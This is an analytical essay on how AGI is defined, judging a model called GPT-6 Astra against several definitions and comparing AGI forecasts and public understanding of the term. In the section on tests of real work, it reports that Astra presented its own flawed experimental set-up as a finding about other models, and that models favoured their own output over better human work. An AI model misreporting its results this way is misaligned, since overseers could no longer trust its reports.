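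Astra did less well at office work. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes a version of the test with 657 tasks in finance, sales, support and similar departments, using simulated copies of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. The model must also obey the company's rules. OpenAI gives no human scores for these tests, so Astra's 41.4% does not show how it compares with an office worker. Later models have scored higher in most departments. On Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, Google's Gemini 4 Neon reached 68% in marketing and operations, but the best score in human resources was only about 43%, from GPT-6.2 Astra.

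Astra wasn't clearly ahead of its competitors either. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch's general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, though Fable 5.1 did better at software engineering. On another general index, which OpenAI included in its own results, Fable 5.1 led by 65.7 to 61.2. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its overall ability should probably say the same of Fable 5.1.

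### Tests of real work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over to AI.

Astra and Fable 5.1 had the highest average score, 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that AI may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones.

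One of Astra's mistakes is especially relevant to self-improvement. It ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, whereas an experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index. Two Claude models reached the standard of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and prefer their own output to better human work.

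Epoch is a single research organisation, and its tasks are not typical of the whole economy. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid freelance projects and measures how often human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the highest rate has risen from 2.5% when the test began to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. The figures don't include Astra.

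A third test seems to contradict these results. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from many occupations, GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts. But Epoch AI notes that AI's economic effects remained muted, and concludes that the test doesn't fully reflect real work. Epoch's own tasks also require a model to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's employees have to.

All these results describe AI at one moment, and it is improving fast. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from its set because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

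### The AGI Society's review and the ten tasks

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests researchers had proposed over several decades. The society concluded that AGI has no generally accepted test and that nobody had tested Astra on some of the proposed abilities. For Turing's imitation game, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models.

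The society also distinguished between what Astra can do and what OpenAI's models can do together. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "systems", so the work of both models could count towards it. But Huang and Brockman were talking about Astra, which helped to formalise and verify the proof and did not produce it.

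One of the tests in the review comes from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the ten tasks they agreed on. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI systems can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if they can't. A panel of judges will decide. An unsigned news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that Marcus thought Astra met only one or two of the ten, though this is weak evidence.

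Forrester, a research and consulting company, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. A reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage's bet points out that three of them require Pulitzer-calibre writing, Oscar-calibre writing and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Even a system that did the other seven would have to succeed at one of these three to reach eight, and almost no human could do any of them.

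Forrester's objection is right if the list tests whether AI matches an ordinary adult. But Marcus and Brundage took their tasks from two essays, one on AGI and one on matching leading humans. The list therefore combines two standards, and a system that fails it may still meet the lower one.

### Six definitions applied to Astra

The table applies six of the definitions to GPT-6 Astra.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
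|---|---|---|
| Matches a well-educated adult in all ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Untested | Nobody has published a full set of scores. Long-term memory is the likeliest failure. |
| Outdoes the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (Greenblatt) | Not met | Astra is exceptional at mathematics but fell short of the standard for Epoch's ordinary employees. |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Met at "Emerging", untested at "Competent" | The ChatGPT of 2023 was already Emerging. Nobody has compared Astra with skilled adults on an agreed range of tasks. |
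| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not met | Astra has no body for physical work, and people still have to check and correct much of its office work. |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Met for one set of games, otherwise untested | Astra needed fewer actions than people on ARC-AGI-3, which covers few human skills. |
| Builds its successor without human help | Not met, on the public evidence | OpenAI has described Astra as an assistant to researchers, not a replacement for them. |

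Astra clearly meets only one definition in full, the "Emerging" level. Some of the other verdicts could change if the definitions were read differently.

In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can, for example, keep notes and search its earlier work after it runs out of room for new text. A manager would reasonably say that it remembers. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' rules, these notes and searches would count as hiding a weakness in memory, and Astra would probably lose points.

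The conclusion about economic work is firmer because it holds whether or not physical jobs count. Astra fails the definition if they do. Even if only office work counts, Astra would have to do most of it better than people, with little supervision, and Epoch's evidence suggests it doesn't.

Astra is hard to judge by the efficient-learning definition because counting its actions measures how much practice it needed inside each game, but not how much relevant knowledge it brought from training. The games assume only basic ideas such as objects and numbers, which reduces the advantage of that knowledge but doesn't remove it. Under Chollet's stricter definition, which takes prior knowledge into account, Astra's learning could look much less efficient than a person's.

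Astra's training gives some evidence about self-improvement. Siegler quotes Aidan Clark of OpenAI as saying that Astra was the company's first release in which earlier models played a significant part in supervising the training. Latent Space, a technology newsletter, reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. That description implies that Astra helps with research but doesn't direct it. The mistake in Epoch's pilot experiment also suggests that Astra still needs someone to check its conclusions, and METR's assessors reached a similar view of Anthropic's models in October.

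Two months after the launch, a newer model came closer to meeting one definition. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and he judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI. He found that it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. He states that his definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs, which makes his verdict easier to interpret than Huang's.

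### The argument that AGI came earlier

Some researchers think the September claims were several years late. Musser describes the reasoning behind the 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig said that AGI had arrived. A language model learns only to predict the next word, but Agüera y Arcas argues that it can't do this well without learning a great deal about the world that the text describes. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability.

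Someone with brain damage can lose the use of language and still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in a language model. The model can also use other programs for tasks it does poorly, so the range of things a user can ask it to do has no fixed limit.

This is a good argument that the models of 2023 were general. It doesn't show that they were good at the things they attempted, but it doesn't need to, because Agüera y Arcas treats generality and ability as separate questions. By his definition, Astra is a much better AGI than its predecessors but can't have been the first.

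The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made the stronger claim in *Nature* in 2026 that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. In their view, general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject claims that AGI has arrived in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* and in a shorter version published in *Nature*. They argue that such claims mistake high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the real world. The evidence from Astra partly supports each side. Astra quickly learns unfamiliar games, so it is doing more than repeating answers from its training. But it also misreads its own failed experiment despite solving research-level mathematics, so it is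 less flexible than its best scores suggest.

A fair comparison must allow a machine some weaknesses, but it is less clear how many. It is also unclear whether a weakness that no healthy adult has, such as being unable to form lasting memories, should count for more than one that many adults have, such as not knowing tax law.

### Facts and standards

A disagreement about AGI is factual if a test result could settle it without anyone changing their definition. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. Researchers could test this by giving Astra and a few eight-year-olds the same list of simple tasks. Whether Astra can remember a story for two days and whether it can do a month of an accountant's work unaided are also questions of fact.

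Other disputes would remain even if everyone accepted the same results. Both of Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are undisputed, but people disagree about which set-up should count. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Agüera y Arcas also knows how much text the models read, but he and Bach disagree about whether AGI requires learning efficiently, so a new benchmark result would not settle their disagreement. Similarly, the two sides in the argument over Marcus and Brundage's list disagree about whether AGI requires the abilities of a Nobel laureate.

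Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney does not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to support the claim. The lack of a stable definition counts equally against confidently denying that Astra is AGI. Once someone supplies a definition, as Mollick did, the question becomes largely factual.

Ben Goertzel's complaint is harder to classify. He told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first claim is about facts, though few people could do Astra's mathematics themselves. The second might also be about facts, but Goertzel would first have to say what Astra would need to produce to show a creative spark.

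## How the choice of definition changes a forecast

People who disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI will also disagree about when AGI will come, even if they expect the same progress. Surveys and forecasting websites where people have given dates for several definitions show how large this effect is.

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

The largest gap comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers conducted in autumn 2023 and published in a journal in October 2025. The survey described the same kind of AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents had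 to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. This gap is odd because an occupation consists largely of tasks. A radiologist reads scans, talks to patients and advises surgeons. If machines could do each of these tasks better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why a human would keep the job for another 69 years.

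Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, people had to estimate when four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, could be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task, or ignored the instruction about adoption.

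The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of the event. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For HLMI, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight. Sarma and colleagues put such framing effects at ten to fifteen years, so a forecast can move by a decade or more even when the definition stays the same.

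In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL. They then moved 13 and 48 years earlier in one year, which cut the gap between them from 104 years to 69. The gap more likely shrank because forecasts of very distant dates are unstable than because researchers learned much about the difference between tasks and occupations. Someone who can't tell whether an event is 90 or 140 years away can switch between the two on little evidence.

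The survey is now mainly a record of what researchers believed in 2023. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Less than three years later, an internal OpenAI model produced a proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

People who quote the survey sometimes change its definitions. Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment, although the question told respondents to ignore adoption. In one passage they also describe HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person. That wording comes from an older survey and is a much easier standard to meet than "every task".

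### A newer panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate short-term forecasts. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, defined as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The median date was 2050, as reported in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"; Lee, 2026).

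This definition is easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the rest, and lets the machine cost more than a person. It is harder in one way, because it compares the machine with a leading expert. The panel also answered more than two years later, after a period of rapid progress, yet gave a date three years later than the HLMI forecast. Forecasts evidently depend on who is asked as well as on the definition.

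Both dates were 24 years away when the forecasters gave them. Sarma and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they are asked. The evidence for this is limited, and the earlier surveys don't fit it well, since the HLMI date was 45 years away in 2016 and 38 years away in 2022.

Some evidence suggests that 2050 is too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But a group that misjudged those 18 months could still be right about 2050.

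### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast future events. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules for determining when it has been answered. Two of its questions are popular sources of predicted dates for AGI.

The weaker question, from Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, concerns a "weakly general" system. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the four tests such a system must pass, all of which a typical college-educated person could complete easily:

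- Pass a version of Turing's imitation game at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award, by convincing judges that it is the human.
- Score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a language test that requires knowledge of the world. For example, if a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, the system has to know that "it" is the trophy.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using only images of the pages.
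- Explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 game *Montezuma's Revenge* on an Atari console, using only the screen and standard controls, after less than 100 hours of play.

*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) sets harder conditions. The imitation game lasts two hours, the judges ask difficult questions, and the participants can exchange images and sound as well as text. The system must also answer questions well across many fields and assemble a model car. The standard is now what at least some people can do, rather than what a typical graduate can do. One unified system must pass every test, so a collection of separate programs would not qualify.

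In mid-2026, the Metaculus medians were 3 September 2027 for the weaker question and 8 November 2030 for the stronger one, a gap of a little over three years. By mid-November 2026, the median for the stronger question had moved to 15 April 2030.

The forecasts for the two questions have moved differently. In October 2025, the median for the stronger question was still in 2033, so it has moved more than three years closer in about a year. The median for the weaker question, on weakly general AI, was already in the second half of 2027 at that time and has hardly changed since. Before that, it had been getting later even though AI was improving enormously. The Metaculus median was 18 October 2025 when someone opened a market called *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, and it later moved to 11 December 2026.

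The Atari game is probably the main reason. The question stays open until a system has passed all four tests, and gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick said the game was the only one left. A trader in the 2025 market bet against weak AGI because of the game and the requirement for a unified system, not because of doubt about general ability.

AI companies have little reason to run this test, since customers won't pay for a language model that can explore a pyramid in a 1984 video game. Suppose a capable system already exists, but there is only a 30% chance each year that someone tests it under the exact rules. The chance that the question is still open after two years is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the median forecast should be about two years away. Further progress in AI would not bring that date forward, because it would depend only on when someone runs the test.

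Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting websites probably give earlier dates than surveys because a question with checkable rules has a narrower target. That is true when the rules cover only part of what people mean by AGI, but a single neglected requirement can make the date later.

The stronger question also requires the system to assemble a model car, so its forecast date depends partly on progress in robotics. A system that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would not meet that requirement. The date is still more informative about AI than the weaker question's date, because companies want robots that can handle small parts.

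### Forecasts of self-improvement

Jack Clark of Anthropic has put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. He told Axios that someone would be able to ask such a system to make a better version of itself, and it would do so "completely autonomously". But in the essay that Cunningham quotes, Clark describes a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor. If a company had such a system in 2028 but kept its researchers in charge for safety reasons, the forecast would be correct under the essay's wording even though no model had trained its successor.

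The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, publishes more detailed forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only small changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and explained a simple way to calculate the date.

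The method starts from the speed-up that AI gives a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2, which is a gain of 1 over working without AI. He assumed that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20, or a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one of his numbers at a time. The alternative values also come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

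| Change | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| An automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 32, not 20 | 25 | September 2028 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months, not 5 | 15 | November 2027 |
| The present speed-up is 1.04, not 2 | 44 | April 2030 |

Raising the threshold by more than half delays the forecast date by less than four months, because the gain is growing exponentially. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today affects the date far more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found an even larger effect in the group's full model. With the definition unchanged, adjusting one of that model's 33 parameters, which controls whether progress on long tasks speeds up, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

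*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the latest update, came out on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They now describe this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

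METR's report was the largest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Some of their simpler methods now give the second half of 2027, while one based on employees' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. These methods share some evidence from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is less informative than it seems.

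The forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. The group adopted a similar condition in August, after realising that its members had been making different assumptions. This condition is as important as the definition, because if governments paused AI research in early 2027, the absence of a superhuman researcher wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong.

### An event that outsiders may not see

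Anyone can check how a public model does on an exam, but a model would train its successor inside a company, and outsiders might not learn about it for months. The company might exaggerate what the model had done to attract investors, or keep quiet to avoid alerting regulators and competitors.

Even the public version of METR's report on Anthropic omits the specific evidence for ruling out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic has promised to publish more about how AI tools speed up its work, according to Axios, but a forecaster can't assume that every company will do so. Sarma and colleagues see this as a collective problem, because a company that reports its progress may lose out to competitors that don't.

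Recursive self-improvement may also have no single start date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that it isn't technically one moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun, with people less and less involved and progress set to keep accelerating. Even that point could be hard to date. Staff might stop writing code in one year, stop choosing experiments in the next, and continue to approve each training run after that, so two inspectors could reasonably give dates a year or more apart.

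### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasters can also agree on what AGI is and give dates for different stages of its arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages:

- **Capability:** a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** people use the ability in widely available products or in their work.
- **Social change:** the effects become measurable in areas such as employment, productivity or national security.

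Suppose a laboratory builds a system in 2029 that can prepare any tax return better than an accountant. Regulators approve it in 2032, and by 2040 it has halved the number of accountants. An AI researcher who predicted the capability for 2029 and an economist who predicted the job losses for 2040 would both be right. Sarma and colleagues give a similar example, in which one person predicts "AGI by 2030" and another predicts no major effect on labour until 2045.

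The intervals are hard to estimate. Productivity in American factories rose two to four decades after they began to adopt electricity, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release. Software can spread quickly because people already own the computers they need.

HLMI and FAOL belong to the first stage, since respondents had to think about feasibility. The Metaculus questions also require a public announcement, so a secret system wouldn't count. Transformative AI belongs to the third stage by definition. Mowshowitz adds other events that people may mean by "AI timelines", including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

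### Disagreement that definitions don't explain

The table compares the main forecasts.

| What has to happen | Who made the forecast, and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Machines could do every occupation (FAOL) | AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 50% by 2116 |
| Machines can do every task (HLMI) | AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 50% by 2047 |
| AI beats top experts on 90% of non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 (Lee) | Median 2050 |
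| One system passes the harder tests, including the model car | Metaculus, November 2026 | Median April 2030 |
| One system passes the easier tests, including the Atari game | Metaculus, mid-2026 | Median September 2027 |
| AI fully trains its successor | Clark, 2026 (Axios) | More than 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI replaces a company's researchers | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |

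The range of forecasts reflects differences between forecasters as well as between definitions. Lifland and colleagues also forecast top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a higher standard of ability than the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet they give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the institute's median is 2050. The higher standard would make their date later, so it can't be the reason theirs is more than twenty years earlier.

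People also disagree when the definition and the evidence are the same. Mowshowitz read the same METR report as the AI Futures group and thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less, even though the term "Millennium Prize problem" is clearly defined. These examples support the RAND report's conclusion that definitions explain only some of the disagreement.

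How much a definition matters also depends on what the forecaster expects to happen. Someone who thinks automated research will quickly lead to every other ability will give similar dates for almost all definitions. The AI Futures group, for example, thinks the superhuman researcher and top-expert-dominating AI may arrive only months apart. Someone who expects slow progress in robotics, or long delays between experiments, may put decades between the same two events, so their forecast for "AGI" is almost useless unless they define the term.

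### Rewriting "AGI by 2030"

Some prominent forecasts of AGI still don't define it. Lee discusses the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, whose final prediction for the following year is "AGI 2027". Benaich scored his ten predictions from the previous year, counting two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But to score this one, he will have to choose a definition of AGI after he knows what happened.

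A vague forecast can be clarified after it is made. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" precise enough for events to prove it true or false. But whoever clarifies a forecast later may choose a meaning that the forecaster never intended, so it is better to write the rules for judging a forecast before making it.

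Even the date in "AGI by 2030" is ambiguous, because it could mean the start or the end of the year. The three questions below use the end of 2030, and each is based on one family of definitions.

Under a human-level definition, a forecaster could estimate the probability that an independent laboratory will report by 31 December 2030 that one AI system has scored at or above the human median on each of the ten faculties Burnell and colleagues proposed. The human sample would be 1,000 adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same tools as the system.

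This version specifies the comparator, settles the argument about tools, and would reveal a serious weakness that an average might hide. However, failure in a single faculty could keep the question open, much as the Atari game has done on Metaculus. Requiring only nine of the ten would solve that problem but would let a system qualify even without any long-term memory. The answer would also be of little use for predicting employment, because a system could match the median adult at everything and still be a poor lawyer.

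Under a capability-based definition, the question to forecast could be whether, by 31 December 2030, one AI system will complete at least 450 of 500 work tasks as well as the median person paid to do each of them in 2026, at no more than the human cost. An independent body would draw the tasks at random from those that people do entirely on a computer, and professionals would judge the results without knowing who had produced them.

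Part of this wording comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a 2019 survey. Its definition of human-level machine intelligence covered more than 90% of the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and used the median person paid to do each task in 2019 as the standard. Fixing the year stops the standard from rising as workers get better AI tools, and fixing the list of tasks stops it from changing as the economy does. A system can fail 50 tasks and still meet the definition, so a single unusual task can't keep it from qualifying.

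The question leaves out physical work and the ability to learn a new job. It may also overstate what the system can do in an office, since someone who can do each task separately may still be bad at deciding which to do first. For a system near the threshold, the result would depend partly on luck. A system that could do exactly 90% of all such tasks would have about an even chance of passing.

Under the self-improvement definition, forecasters could predict whether an independent inspector with full access to an AI company's records will confirm, by 31 December 2030, that an AI system developed a better successor without human help. People could supply the computers and set the initial goal, but they couldn't choose experiments, write code or correct mistakes. The successor would have to beat the earlier system on private tests chosen in advance.

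This is the closest of the three to Clark's forecast, and it concerns an event that could change how fast everything else happens. It doesn't require anyone to decide what general intelligence is, but for the same reason, a "yes" would show only that the system could do AI research. A "no" would also be hard to interpret, because a company might have a capable system but sensibly refuse to let it work unsupervised.

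The weakest part of the question is its reliance on an inspector. If no company let one in, the rules would have to specify whether the answer was "no" or "unknown". "Unknown" is more accurate, but forecasters would then get no score, and a company could prevent a "yes" by keeping its records private.

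## Explaining AGI to people outside the field

A newspaper reader may get only a sentence explaining AGI, while forecasters can write pages of rules for a question about it. Researchers have published little on what non-specialists think the term means. Most surveys measure hopes and fears about AI in general, or explain AGI before asking about it.

### What people know about the term

Many people probably don't know what "AGI" stands for. In *My hobby*, the blogger nablatheta describes asking 38 people at NeurIPS 2024, the biggest gathering of AI researchers, and only 63% knew. Wrong answers included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence". Early results from asking strangers on the street suggested that the figure for the general public would be close to zero.

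Those polls were small and informal, but in a larger survey, most respondents didn't know what another common abbreviation stands for either. YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April what "LLM" stands for. Only 34% correctly chose "large language model", and 48% weren't sure. Among people who use AI every day, 41% got it right.

The closest thing to a test of how people understand "AGI" on its own is a 2023 survey reported in Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*. It asked a nationally representative sample of US adults when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would arrive, without defining any of them. The median answers were 2 years for AGI and 5 years for each of the others.

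Researchers usually define AGI as AI at or above the human level, so people who expected it three years before human-level AI may have taken "general" to mean something easier, or they may have been guessing. People gave the same answers for human-level AI and superintelligence, perhaps because they expected both to arrive together or saw little difference between the terms. Metaculus forecasters, using written criteria, put AGI about nine years away at the time. The public expected it sooner, which suggests that the two groups had different events in mind, though the public may have expected faster progress.

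Surveys that explain AGI first can't show what people already understand the term to mean. In *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, Jones and Skiena (2024) found that American adults agreed more strongly in 2023 than in 2021 that people could build AGI, but respondents had first received an explanation of the term.

News reports often conflate AGI with superintelligence. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* gives "Superintelligence or AGI" a single definition. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* treats answers about superintelligence as opinions about AGI, and guesses that the average person will think of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Musser opens his article on the meaning of AGI with Skynet and HAL 9000, the killer computer in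 *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A reader who learned the term from the news could reasonably conclude that AGI means a machine far more intelligent than people, and perhaps a hostile one.

### What "human-level" suggests

A system could match people at every task while working quite differently from a brain. But calling a machine "as intelligent as a person" can suggest that it resembles a person in other ways. Google's public definition, quoted in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), adds to this impression by describing AGI as AI that "aims to mimic the cognitive abilities of the human brain".

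Some people may also assume that the machine is conscious. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that 20% of US adults in 2023 thought AI was already sentient, meaning that it could have experiences such as pain or pleasure. Knowing how a program works doesn't always prevent this reaction. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), IBM's introduction to the subject, retells the story of ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that mostly turned its user's statements into questions. Its inventor's secretary had watched him build it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

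This misreading is probably not the most common one. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, people most often thought of chatbots when they heard "AI", and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction (McClain, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). "AGI" might bring science fiction to mind more often, since it describes something less familiar.

"Human-level" also wrongly suggests that a machine is about equally good at everything. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) warns that talk of AGI in marketing encourages people to think AI has superhuman intelligence, and that people who believe this may rely on machine translation in an emergency even for languages it handles badly. A hospital that has seen a program translate Spanish very well might trust it with one of those languages and give a patient unsafe instructions.

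Yet people recognise that AI's abilities are uneven when asked about one task at a time. In July 2026, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* found that 44% of Americans thought AI was better than humans at factual questions and 18% thought it was worse. For questions that require creativity, the figures were 25% and 37%. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, a poll from August 2025, asked people to compare AI in ten years' time with professionals. While 57% expected it to be better at translation, only 32% expected it to be better at diagnosing illness, and another 32% expected it to be worse. An explanation that names particular tasks can therefore build on what the public already understands, whereas the term "human-level" hides the unevenness.

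Finally, the phrase may suggest that AI will stop improving when it matches people. The best evidence comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The survey used descriptions of "Expert-level AI" and "Superhuman AI" instead of the term "AGI". Few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, although they had just been told that many AI researchers believe this could take months or even weeks.

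That answer isn't necessarily a misunderstanding. Progress could slow down after AI takes over research, as in the growth model, so someone could understand both descriptions and still doubt that the change would be quick. A good explanation should say that nothing about the human level would stop AI from going beyond it, without promising that this will happen quickly.

### What the other definitions suggest

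OpenAI's phrase "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" can sound as if most jobs have already gone, because people usually think of work as employment. An accountant who hears that AGI has arrived, but whose whole department is still at work, could just as easily conclude that the claim is false. Whether people still have their jobs doesn't show whether a machine could do the work.

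"Self-improvement" is perhaps the hardest term to understand without help. The actual work is more like running a laboratory to produce a new model, while the old model stays unchanged. The term is confusing because in everyday English it means things like taking evening classes or going to the gym, so when applied to a computer it suggests a program that rewrites itself alone and becomes smarter.

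The name may also affect how dangerous the idea sounds. In nablatheta's polls, 6% of Americans thought building superintelligent AI would be a good idea and 75% thought it a bad one. For recursively self-improving AI, the figures were 12% and 69%. The difference is small, and nablatheta doesn't give the sample sizes, so it could be chance. But recursively self-improving AI is hardly a milder prospect, since recursive self-improvement is one of the main ways people expect superintelligence to arise.

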